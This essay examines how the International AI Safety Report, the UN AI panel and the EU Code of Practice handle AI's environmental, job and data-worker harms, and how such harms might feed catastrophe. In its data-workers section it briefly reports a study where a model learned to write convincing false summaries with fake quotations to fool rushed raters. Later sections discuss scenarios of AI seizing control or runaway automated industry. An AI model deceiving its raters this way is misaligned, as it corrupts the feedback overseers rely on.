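Bengio and colleagues explicitly limit the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

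This partly answers Dobbe, one of the edition's informal reviewers. Readers now know the criterion but still know little about how the team chose it. Bengio's foreword mentions "extensive consultation" without identifying who wanted which topics removed.

The 2026 edition gives very little explanation for dropping environmental impacts. Its main text lists human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader concerns for others to assess. Only a footnote mentions that the 2025 edition covered environmental impacts and this one doesn't. Computer Weekly seems to have missed the change, since its article on the 2026 edition lists the environment among the topics covered.

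Emma Strubell, whose carbon estimates Bender and colleagues used, was in the writing group in 2025 but not in 2026. Her absence is probably a result of the narrower scope.

### Why jobs pass the test and the footprint doesn't

The 2026 labor chapter finds that AI will probably automate many cognitive tasks, especially in knowledge work. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but it did show signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for lost ones. These findings describe the effects of older, less capable models, so they are a poor guide to the effects of current ones.

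Job loss passes the frontier test because employers can only replace workers with a model that can do the work. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. Each such improvement exposes more jobs to replacement. Some theorists also think mass job loss could weaken human control over AI, which would make job loss even more relevant to the report's main concerns.

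AI's environmental footprint falls outside the report's scope because a model doesn't need any particular ability to use electricity. An old, mediocre model on inefficient servers can waste more electricity than a new one. Excluding harms that don't depend on a model's abilities is consistent, and it doesn't imply that environmental harm is less serious. Harms that are already happening can still be in scope, since the report says that some emerging risks are already causing documented damage.

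The distinction isn't clean, though. According to the 2025 edition, developers had made AI more capable largely by using much more computation, and therefore more energy. For years, the environmental footprint grew as a direct result of advancing the frontier, so someone could reasonably say that such a harm "arises at the frontier". The definition excludes this harm only if it covers harm from what a model can do but not harm from developing those capabilities.

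The 2026 edition still mentions energy. Bengio and colleagues write that a shortage of energy or data could slow AI's progress before 2030, but the report no longer examines how AI's electricity use affects the climate.

Uncertainty is an even weaker reason to treat the two harms differently, because environmental impacts are uncertain too. One forecast of energy use by American data centers ranges from 270 to 930 TWh. The best defense is that much of the uncertainty about AI's current energy and water use exists because companies don't publish the numbers, which a panel of experts can't fix by analyzing the literature. But this applies only to current use. Future demand depends on how capable models become and how many people use them, and those same questions make job losses hard to predict.

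So the case for dropping the environment depends heavily on the remaining reason, that someone else would cover it.

### Data workers

No edition has had a chapter on data workers, but the 2025 edition discussed them in a paragraph on "ghost work" in its chapter on the global research divide. The paragraph describes mostly hidden and often precarious work in poorer countries, with heavy workloads, erratic schedules and few protections. Outsourcing platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labor. Some workers see graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The paragraph also says the work can give people opportunities, but it has no figures on pay or on how many people do the work.

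The earlier edition oddly discusses the people whom AI companies already pay to improve their models in a chapter about which countries can do AI research, rather than in the labor chapter, which is about jobs that AI might take away. The 2026 edition dropped the research chapter and has no heading on data work.

Yet there is a stronger case that data work passes the frontier test than that the environmental footprint does. In its discussion of loss of control, the 2025 edition describes a study in which people rated an AI system's summaries under time pressure. The system learned to write increasingly convincing false summaries, including fake quotations that the raters believed. If rushed ratings can train a model to deceive people, then raters' working conditions affect a risk that both editions cover. The paragraph on ghost work doesn't mention this connection.

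### What the UN panel took up

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was well placed to take over the dropped subjects. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two of its other 38 members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to both editions of the Safety Report. But the panel had no members when the 2026 edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly had created it in 2025 and appointed its members later that February, which left them less than five months to produce a preliminary report.

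That report puts the environment in a chapter called "Security, systems and environmental implications", together with cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter's summary doesn't mention the environment, but one of the chapter's six key points covers it in about 70 words. It says training and using AI require ever more computing, which raises energy and water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and demand for critical minerals. The United Nations panel adds that the global South suffers disproportionately and that rebound effects may cancel out efficiency gains.

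All of this is plausible, but it includes no numbers. The panel had some available, since one of the six works it cites here is Google's study of its AI services, which estimated that a typical text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about a quarter of a milliliter of water. By contrast, the same chapter devotes more than a page to AI's hacking abilities, with figures throughout. It reports, for example, that AI found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

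The United Nations panel mentions the environment again in a list of evidence gaps, saying there is still no standardized measurement and reporting of AI's environmental effects across its whole life cycle. This gap is real and important, but the 2025 edition noted the lack of public information 18 months earlier and still devoted eleven pages to the environment.

The panel gives work much more attention. It wants "good jobs", which it defines as jobs with fair compensation, worker autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. It prefers to discuss tasks, new kinds of work and job quality rather than simple displacement. As historical evidence, it cites the finding that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that hadn't existed in 1940.

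The more recent evidence is mixed. An earlier study from the Stanford lab that Faisal cites found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that institutions make a difference. That may be right, but comparing two countries with different data and methods can't establish it. The panel also warns that companies may be exaggerating AI's role in layoffs.

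The most alarming scenario in the United Nations report comes from an economic model of full automation. In that model, once AI performs more than about 80% of tasks, wages collapse and workers' share of national income falls from around 60% toward zero, even as total output rises about tenfold. Other models in the report predict far smaller effects, and in one of them AI adds under 1% to productivity over ten years. This range is a good reason to keep studying jobs at the frontier.

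The panel never applies its definition of good jobs to data workers, though they would be an obvious test of it. Many have low pay, little autonomy and no reliable route to better work. The report mentions "data collection and annotation" as one step in a supply chain whose full impacts need more investigation. It also says that developers are turning to synthetic data because high-quality human-labeled data is becoming a bottleneck. Neither passage is about the people who do the labeling.

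The panel did much better with some of the other subjects that the Safety Report dropped:

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Chapter of about 9 pages | Chapter of about 5 pages | Much of the chapter on the economy |
| Environment | Chapter of about 11 pages | Dropped | One key point and one evidence gap |
| Data work | One paragraph | No heading | Two passing mentions |
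| Bias | Chapter | Dropped | Discussed as a matter of human rights |
| Privacy | Chapter | Dropped | Discussed as a matter of human rights |
| Copyright | Chapter | Dropped | Passing mentions |

Bias and privacy match the "broader concerns" that the 2026 edition named in its main text. The environment and copyright appeared only in the footnote, and the panel gave them much less attention. This is what one would expect if nobody had clearly passed those two topics to the panel, though it may be a coincidence.

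### Is the division of work a good reason?

Dividing the work is sensible in principle, because one report can't cover everything well and two reports that repeat each other waste the time of scarce experts. The British government made the same argument when it left mass automation and discrimination out of the 2023 summit. The argument holds only if another body does the work well enough that policymakers don't lose anything.

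The International Energy Agency is clearly better placed than the Safety Report to study electricity demand. It has more data and more energy specialists, and its forecasts have already replaced those in the 2025 edition. But if coverage by other bodies were reason enough to drop a topic, the report would have to drop jobs too, since the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and national statistics offices all study employment. Bengio's team kept that chapter, evidently because they saw some value in having AI experts consider the economic evidence alongside forecasts of what models will be able to do. The same combination would be useful for electricity demand.

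Another part of the UN did take up the environment in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs* that United Nations University published a study of AI's carbon, water and land footprint in June. St. John (2026) writes in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* that the UN expected AI's energy use, water use and pollution to double in four years. Later in June, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which companies would measure and disclose their impacts. He also asked them to run their facilities on renewable electricity by 2030.

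That makes the division of work look better than it does from the panel's report alone. If companies joined the initiative, it would also help fill the measurement gap that the panel identified about a week later. But the panel didn't cite the university's study when it discussed the environment, perhaps because the study came out too late. A government official who wants to compare AI's water use with its other risks therefore has to find a third document, and none of the three covers data workers in any depth.

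The gap may be temporary, because the United Nations panel plans to issue briefs on particular subjects and gives "AI and the environment" as its first example. It lists no brief on data work. The panel's next annual report will inform a global meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel is also free to reuse the 2025 edition's eleven pages on the environment and update the figures, because the British government published that edition under an open license.

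## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 55 requires any company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, whether it comes from the model's development, sale or use. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

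"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in the *International AI Safety Report*. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

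The definition mentions neither the environment nor jobs. Damage to either could count as harm to society as a whole, so whether the definition covers it depends largely on how strictly one reads "specific to". The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from hundreds of participants. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

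### The environment and jobs in the drafts

The experts published drafts on November 14, 2024, December 19, 2024 and March 11, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final Code came out in July 2025. Every version has a short list of risks that all signatories must assess and a longer list of other possible risks. The environment and the economy appear only on the longer list.

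| Version | Short list | Environment and economy on the longer list | What signatories do with the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six risks | "Environmental resources", "economic security", "economic stability" | May identify further risks from it |
| Second draft | Five risks | "The environment", "economic stability" | Commit to considering it |
| Third draft | Four risks | "Risk to the environment", "financial system stability" | May select risks from it |
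| Final Code | Four risks | "The environment", "economic security" | Will draw on it as a set of examples |

Changes to the Code's wording on the economy affected how clearly it covered job losses. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) both referred to "economic stability", which mass unemployment would clearly threaten. The third draft referred instead to "financial system stability", which is about banks and markets, so it had no obvious place for lost jobs. The final Code uses "economic security", which could mean that people have a secure income, but governments often use the phrase for reliable supply chains and protection from foreign pressure.

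The second draft came closest to covering AI's environmental footprint. It listed environmental vulnerability among the sources of risk, with "extensive resource exploitation" as an example. Later versions refer to the vulnerability of the "ecological environment" that a model might affect. This wording fits harm from a model's actions, such as running a dam, better than harm from its infrastructure, such as servers drawing water from an aquifer.

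The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the experts shortened the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets dealt with them better. This explanation covers risks they had considered for the main list, such as large-scale discrimination, which was on it in both earlier drafts. They never gave a separate reason for leaving out the environment or jobs. The laws they named don't justify that omission either, since none of them limits a data center's electricity use or helps people whose jobs have disappeared.

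### The dispute over "specific to"

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, criticized the third draft a week after its publication in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treated both privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The Act requires the Code's drafters to take international approaches into account, but CDT found that the draft made privacy optional and "altogether omitted" the environment.

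CDT was wrong about the environment. The draft lists "risk to the environment" among the optional risks, in the entry after privacy, so the experts treated the environment no worse than privacy. Still, the error makes little practical difference, because a company could ignore any optional risk without breaking a commitment.

CDT mainly objects to the reading of the law behind the list. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk only if it passes a threshold. On the narrow reading, a company then has to assess only the risks that result from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thinks this second condition is unnecessary because any model over the threshold is likely to end up in a huge number of products, so it can amplify old risks through scale alone. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this to some extent, since it describes systemic risks as growing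 with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

CDT also argues that some familiar harms come from advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If getting worse with scale is enough to make a harm "specific" to capability, electricity use also qualifies, because larger models generally take more electricity to train.

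Later that month, CDT's European office joined the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups and academics in an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). It cites a letter from the politicians who negotiated the Act, who thought the definition needed no further narrowing. The open letter also argues that the Act covers models with an impact equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. But that provision, in Article 51, determines which models the rules apply to, not which risks their developers must assess. The open letter is about fundamental rights and child protection, and does not mention the environment or jobs.

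The definition's wording favors the narrow reading. If every large-scale harm from a powerful model counted, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would be almost redundant. CDT's reading has more support elsewhere in the Act. Under Recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, when training uses electricity.

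CDT's case is still weaker for the environment than for the rights it cares about most. Recital 110 names discrimination and privacy, but not energy, water or climate. The argument from international approaches is also weaker now, because the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped environmental impacts. However, Article 1 counts environmental protection among the fundamental rights the Act aims to protect, so environmental damage could arguably qualify as harm to rights as well as to society.

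### What the final Code requires

The final text is a compromise. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, specify four risks for every signatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior

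Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks, drawing on examples that include the environment, economic security, privacy and animal welfare. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. The third draft was less strict because it let a company decline to select anything from the longer list.

Appendix 1.2.1 gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, all from Article 3(65). The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Samwald and colleagues list six other characteristics that contribute but are not essential, including speed, irreversibility, a tendency to set off other risks, and that the risk "increases with model capabilities".

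That last item answers CDT's argument about larger models, at least for the Code. If a risk that grows with capability were automatically specific to it, the experts wouldn't have needed to list the two separately. But they don't explain what else "specific" requires. A workable test is whether advanced capabilities add substantially to the harm. "Specific" can't mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, because people can run manipulation campaigns with much weaker models, or with none.

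### A frontier model's electricity use

On that test, electricity use probably isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since a developer could cut it without changing what the model can do.

However, there is a reasonable case that electricity use is linked to high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities based on the amount of computation used to train it, which takes electricity. Advanced capabilities also create demand, since people wouldn't run a model for hours on a programming job it couldn't do. This makes the argument strongest for the electricity used to run capable models, rather than to train them.

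Whether the impact on the EU market is significant depends on how people use the model. Suppose a training run takes 100 million kilowatt-hours. The EU uses roughly 2,500 TWh of electricity a year, so even if the developer trained the model entirely in Europe, this would be about 0.004% of the total. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt gives a similar result for ordinary chatbot use:

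1 billion prompts a day × 0.24 Wh × 365 days = about 88 million kWh a year

But by the IEA's figures, some newer uses can take a thousand times as much energy per query. A billion such queries a day would use about 88 TWh a year, or 3.5% of the EU's electricity if the servers were all in Europe. No company is known to run nearly that many demanding tasks on one model, but the calculation shows that today's small share is a poor guide to the future, and the Act counts reasonably foreseeable harms.

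Under the Code, each company assesses only the risks from its own model, counting that model's different versions together. The impact therefore looks much smaller than it would if the Code added up the electricity used by every company's models. For example, data centers use a large share of Ireland's electricity, but no single model is responsible for that share.

Electricity use fits the third characteristic somewhat better. Each company that builds a product on a model brings in more users, whose queries take more power. The objection is that this demand only adds up, whereas every product built on the model can inherit a security flaw or a bias. Electricity use therefore qualifies if "propagated" means that an effect grows as more businesses adopt the model, but not if it means that the harm itself passes from one company to the next.

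A company could therefore put the environment on its initial list, conclude that its electricity use isn't a systemic risk, and still comply with the Code. Data work would fail at the first step for the same reason as the electricity used in training.

### The jobs it displaces

The same conclusion would be harder to justify for job displacement, which depends directly on what models can do. The main objection is that some employers replace people with cheap, fairly weak models, as they did with early customer service chatbots.

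This objection is more awkward because the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. The model behind ChatGPT was among the most advanced in the world when freelance writers began losing work to it. A model of the same quality would be far behind today, and the same loss of work would no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities. A harm can therefore fall outside the definition without shrinking, because developers have built better models.

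Job displacement could easily have a significant impact on the EU market. About 200 million people work in the EU. If AI displaced one in 11 of them, the share Goldman Sachs forecasts for the United States, about 18 million people would lose their jobs. Even a tenth of that would be a serious shock. The Danish data that the UN panel cites show almost no effect so far, but the Act covers foreseeable effects, so this isn't a good reason to exclude the risk. Cheaper services could leave the EU market as a whole better off, but that wouldn't cancel the harm to the people who lose their jobs.

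The value chain condition is the easiest to meet. A developer can sell one model to thousands of software companies, whose customers can then all cut the same kind of job within a short period. Labor laws and company politics would slow this down. Each employer also makes its own decision, but so does each person who carries out a cyberattack with AI.

So job displacement arguably has all three characteristics, if "economic security" or "society as a whole" covers it. The better argument for leaving it off the short list is that the Code's procedure would be hard to apply to it. Once a company identifies a systemic risk, the Code requires it to define levels of that risk, decide what is acceptable, and withhold or restrict the model if the risk is too high. It is difficult to see how OpenAI or Google would choose an acceptable number of lost jobs, and most people wouldn't want them to.

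The Code's forecasting requirement would be more useful. Signatories have to estimate when their models will exceed the highest level of risk reached so far. Applied to jobs, this could give governments advance notice that a company expects its models to do most of a translator's or an accountant's work within a year. The company could publish that forecast without deciding how much unemployment is acceptable, but the Code requires such forecasts only for risks the company has already identified as systemic.

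### Where EU law deals with the footprint

The AI Act covers energy mainly through documentation requirements. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, including for models below the systemic risk threshold, except for some free and open-source ones. The Code provides a standard form for this documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep the documents for at least ten years and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code encourages signatories to publish the information but doesn't require it.

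On the form, companies report the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours. For running the model, they report only how much computation a benchmark task takes. This is a serious gap because running models generally takes more energy than training them. The form also leaves out water use and carbon emissions. Unless the Commission sets a common method for measuring energy, each company can choose its own.

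Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request technical standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. By August 2028, the Commission must report on the standards' progress and on whether binding measures are necessary. In the meantime, nothing in the Act limits the energy a developer can use.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious environmental harm, and the Code gives a signatory 15 days to report such harm after learning that its model was involved. But an incident has to come from something an AI system did or from a malfunction. A chemical spill caused by an AI controller would count, but a data center steadily draining an aquifer during normal operation would not. California's SB 53 has much the same limit.

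The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive does more about local effects. It requires data centers in Europe above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year, although the Commission publishes only combined totals. The AI Act's documentation covers training anywhere in the world if the developer sells the model in the EU. Together, they could give regulators a reasonable picture of the footprint, but the public would still see little of it.

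In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and reduce paperwork for smaller companies. It would leave the definition of systemic risk and the energy documentation requirements unchanged.

### What companies have published

Most leading developers signed the Code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both still have to document their models' energy use, because the AI Act itself requires it.

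The best public figures on the footprint came from voluntary studies. Mistral reported in July 2025 that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had caused 20,400 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. Google published its estimate for a typical prompt a month later. Neither study gives the electricity used to train the model, which is the first item in the energy section of the Code's form. Mistral reported carbon and water instead, and Google's estimate excluded training.

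There is even less information on whether signatories take the longer list of risks seriously. They send their detailed reports on each model to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only where this would help reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no risk category for the environment or employment. OpenAI may have considered both and rejected them for good reasons. Outsiders can't check this, but the Commission can, because its power to demand information from developers began in August 2026.

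### Two expert schemes from 2024

While the Code was being drafted, two groups of researchers published lists that they hoped would help. The groups treated environmental and labor harms very differently.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is a review of academic literature. Its researchers found 1,781 documents, screened the 1,452 that remained after removing duplicates, and kept 86. From these they identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk. "Environment" is its own category, alongside "control" and "warfare". "Economy" covers large effects on the labor market as well as labor exploitation. The sources include energy-intensive processes, the ability to automate jobs, and the outsourcing of data labeling to low-income countries. Three of the four harms, all but water use, therefore have a clear place in the taxonomy, which is rare for such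 a framework.

The researchers quote the Act's definition and claim to follow it, but in practice they include any large-scale risk to society. They don't try to show that underpaid data labeling, for example, is specific to high-impact capabilities, which would be impossible. They searched for terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm", not for anything about energy or labor, so these harms came up in literature that was already about large-scale dangers. That is some evidence that academics take them seriously in this context. However, the researchers list whatever the literature mentions without judging plausibility, and they don't report how many of the 86 documents mention each harm, so their list isn't evidence that the harms are likely or severe.

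*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a catalog that standards writers can copy from freely. It divides harms into two domains. Direct harms come from a model's outputs or actions, and include cyberattacks, discrimination and economic harm. "Negative externalities" come mostly from the resources that AI needs, and include environmental damage from running hardware and the exploitation of natural resources and human labor in manufacturing it.

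The exploited workers covered by this scheme are those who make chips and servers. The catalog recommends documenting how people annotated a dataset, but its purpose is to inform developers of the data's limitations rather than to protect the annotators. It has no category for harm to data workers, who are neither hardware workers nor victims of a model's output.

Gipiškis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as the Code's first essential characteristic, but they keep the footprint on the list of harms and call it an externality. Economists use that word for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The usual remedy is to tax or regulate the activity that causes such costs, and testing the model wouldn't reduce them.

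This remedy already exists for carbon in Europe. Power stations in the EU must buy permits for the CO₂ they emit, and the total number of permits falls over time. If a new data center raises demand for electricity from gas, permits become more expensive and other emitters have to cut back, roughly offsetting the increase. This is a much better reason to leave carbon out of the Code than any given in its text. It doesn't apply to models trained in places without such a cap, including most of the United States, and it doesn't cover water use or harms to the people who label the data.

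## Environmental damage as a contributor to catastrophe

Environmental damage from AI could help cause an existential catastrophe, as well as the gradual harm that governments can manage with carbon permits and reporting rules. It could do so in two ways. It could be one of many smaller harms that together weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. Or AI-run industry could keep growing until it uses up the resources people need to live or overheats the environment they depend on.

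### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls a risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her main example is Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, which is asked to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. An "accumulative" risk builds up through less severe disruptions that each weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

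In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad ...", which seems to exclude catastrophes that accumulate from smaller harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this overlooks a real causal path. Each tonne of greenhouse gas does very little, but together these emissions can change the climate irreversibly, and each extra nuclear weapon makes a terrible war slightly more likely. She points out that Ord also describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. In her view, nobody had applied the same idea to existential risk from AI.

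Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than it seems. Ord's definition specifies what counts as the catastrophe and doesn't limit how long its causes can take to build up. Kasirzadeh's path also ends with a trigger and a permanent collapse, so Ord could accept it by calling the collapse the catastrophe and the earlier harms risk factors. In practice, the two views differ in what they lead people to monitor. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe will mostly watch the most advanced AI systems. Kasirzadeh also wants oversight bodies in different sectors to share data on how harms are combining, much as financial regulators look for signs that trouble could spread through the banking system.

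### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The story runs roughly as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
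2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch and profile almost everyone. People censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments fail to fund an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
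5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and riots follow. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario leaves out AI's environmental footprint. Earlier in the paper, she lists "environmental and socioeconomic risks" among AI's social risks, giving the energy used in training and the displacement of workers as examples, but the scenario includes only the economic ones. If anything, AI helps the environment in her version of 2040, where cities use "sustainability assistants" to save resources. She says she chose risks that could have a significant systemic impact, but doesn't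 explain why energy use isn't one.

In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at the same moment. This removed around 1,500 megawatts of demand, and grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage under control. A grid with many such customers could be easier to bring down in a cyberattack. But this danger comes from how data centers connect to the grid, and would be the same if they ran entirely on wind power.

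The scenario is weakest at its end. It describes a global catastrophe, but without an argument that the collapse would be permanent, the catastrophe isn't clearly existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread fast, but it doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

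### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds an argument on this idea that is easier to check than a story, because it separates three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms. The harms will interact, so that the total is much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. And the total will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the claim about interaction is:

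harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses seven sources of harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and higher unemployment, and concentration of wealth and power. These harms interact mainly by making society worse at dealing with problems. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so they have less reason to address them. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

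A society in this condition could end up with a few people holding nearly all power, or with AI systems making most important decisions. It would also be less able to stop an AI from seizing control. Bales claims only that these outcomes are plausible enough to deserve study, not that they are likely.

Bales says in a footnote that the list isn't exhaustive and leaves out AI's effects on the climate. Most writers on catastrophic risk say less about this omission. Climate damage would fit the model well. Floods and heat waves use up emergency budgets, and people with air conditioning and good insurance can ignore them for longer than others can. Environmental damage could therefore be part of a polycrisis, but neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh tries to determine whether AI contributes enough to that damage to matter.

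### Do AI's emissions measurably raise existential risk?

To show that AI's environmental damage contributes to catastrophe, someone would need evidence about AI's net effect on emissions, the resulting warming, and how much that warming adds to existential risk.

The warming is the easiest to estimate. Climate scientists' central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of CO₂ warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Suppose AI alone emitted 350 million tonnes a year, as much as the IEA projected for all data centers in 2035, and kept this up for 50 years:

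350 million tonnes × 50 = 17.5 billion tonnes

17.5 billion ÷ 1,000 billion × 0.45 °C = about 0.008 °C

If total warming reaches 3 °C, AI would account for just under 0.3% of it. Ord guesses that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. If that risk rises in proportion to warming, AI's share would be about three in a million.

Nobody could measure a change that small. Ord warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, an error hundreds of times larger than AI's share. With 8 billion people alive, three in a million still amounts to about 24,000 expected deaths. But AI's emissions probably do most of their harm through ordinary heat deaths, floods and crop failures, which people can count without any theory of existential risk.

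A tiny addition of warming could push the climate over a tipping point, as someone who believes in accumulative risk might object. But nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are, so the expected effect of an addition is still roughly proportional to its size, even though the actual effect would be all or nothing. Suppose a tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next 1 °C of warming. Then an extra 0.008 °C has a 0.8% chance of being what crosses it, and an extra 0.016 °C has twice that chance.

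AI's net effect on emissions is much less certain, and might not be an increase. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of the energy sector's total, several times what data centers were expected to emit. But it said nothing currently guarantees such adoption. These savings are also only potential, while the electricity is already being used. AI can also help companies find and extract more oil and gas, and cheaper production can lead people to consume more.

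Researchers could get better evidence by comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, and by measuring total emissions instead of emissions per unit produced. They would also need to know which power plants exist because of AI. An article in The Nation (2025) reports that the electricity US data centers use is about 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, and that the three gas plants for Meta's data center in Louisiana are designed to run for 30 years. Plants like these could keep emitting even if AI models became far more efficient, because the owner would look for other customers.

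For now, AI's emissions make climate change slightly worse, and there is no good evidence that they noticeably raise existential risk. The link from warming to existential risk is the hardest to study. Evidence that warming contributes to wars between nuclear powers, or to state failures lasting generations, would raise Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, but the estimate would have to rise enormously before AI's 0.3% contribution mattered much. The conclusion would also change if emissions reached the scale of Vanderbauwhede's worst case, in which AI data centers use up the whole global CO₂ budget by 2040.

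### The production web

The other way for AI to cause environmental catastrophe is through industrial growth that people can no longer stop. Critch (2021) introduced the "production web" scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and he and Russell later retold it in *TASRA*. The scenario ends with automated companies using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

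The 2021 post gives three versions of the story, all ending in human extinction. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another the order is reversed. In both, the companies switch to digital currencies because ordinary banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. In the remaining version, the banks automate too and regulators get detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, so the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind.

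Critch tells the story three times to show that the details matter less than the competitive pressure behind them. He calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't help much if a competitor took over its role. Critch therefore wants governments to reduce the competitive pressure, as well as making individual AI systems safe.

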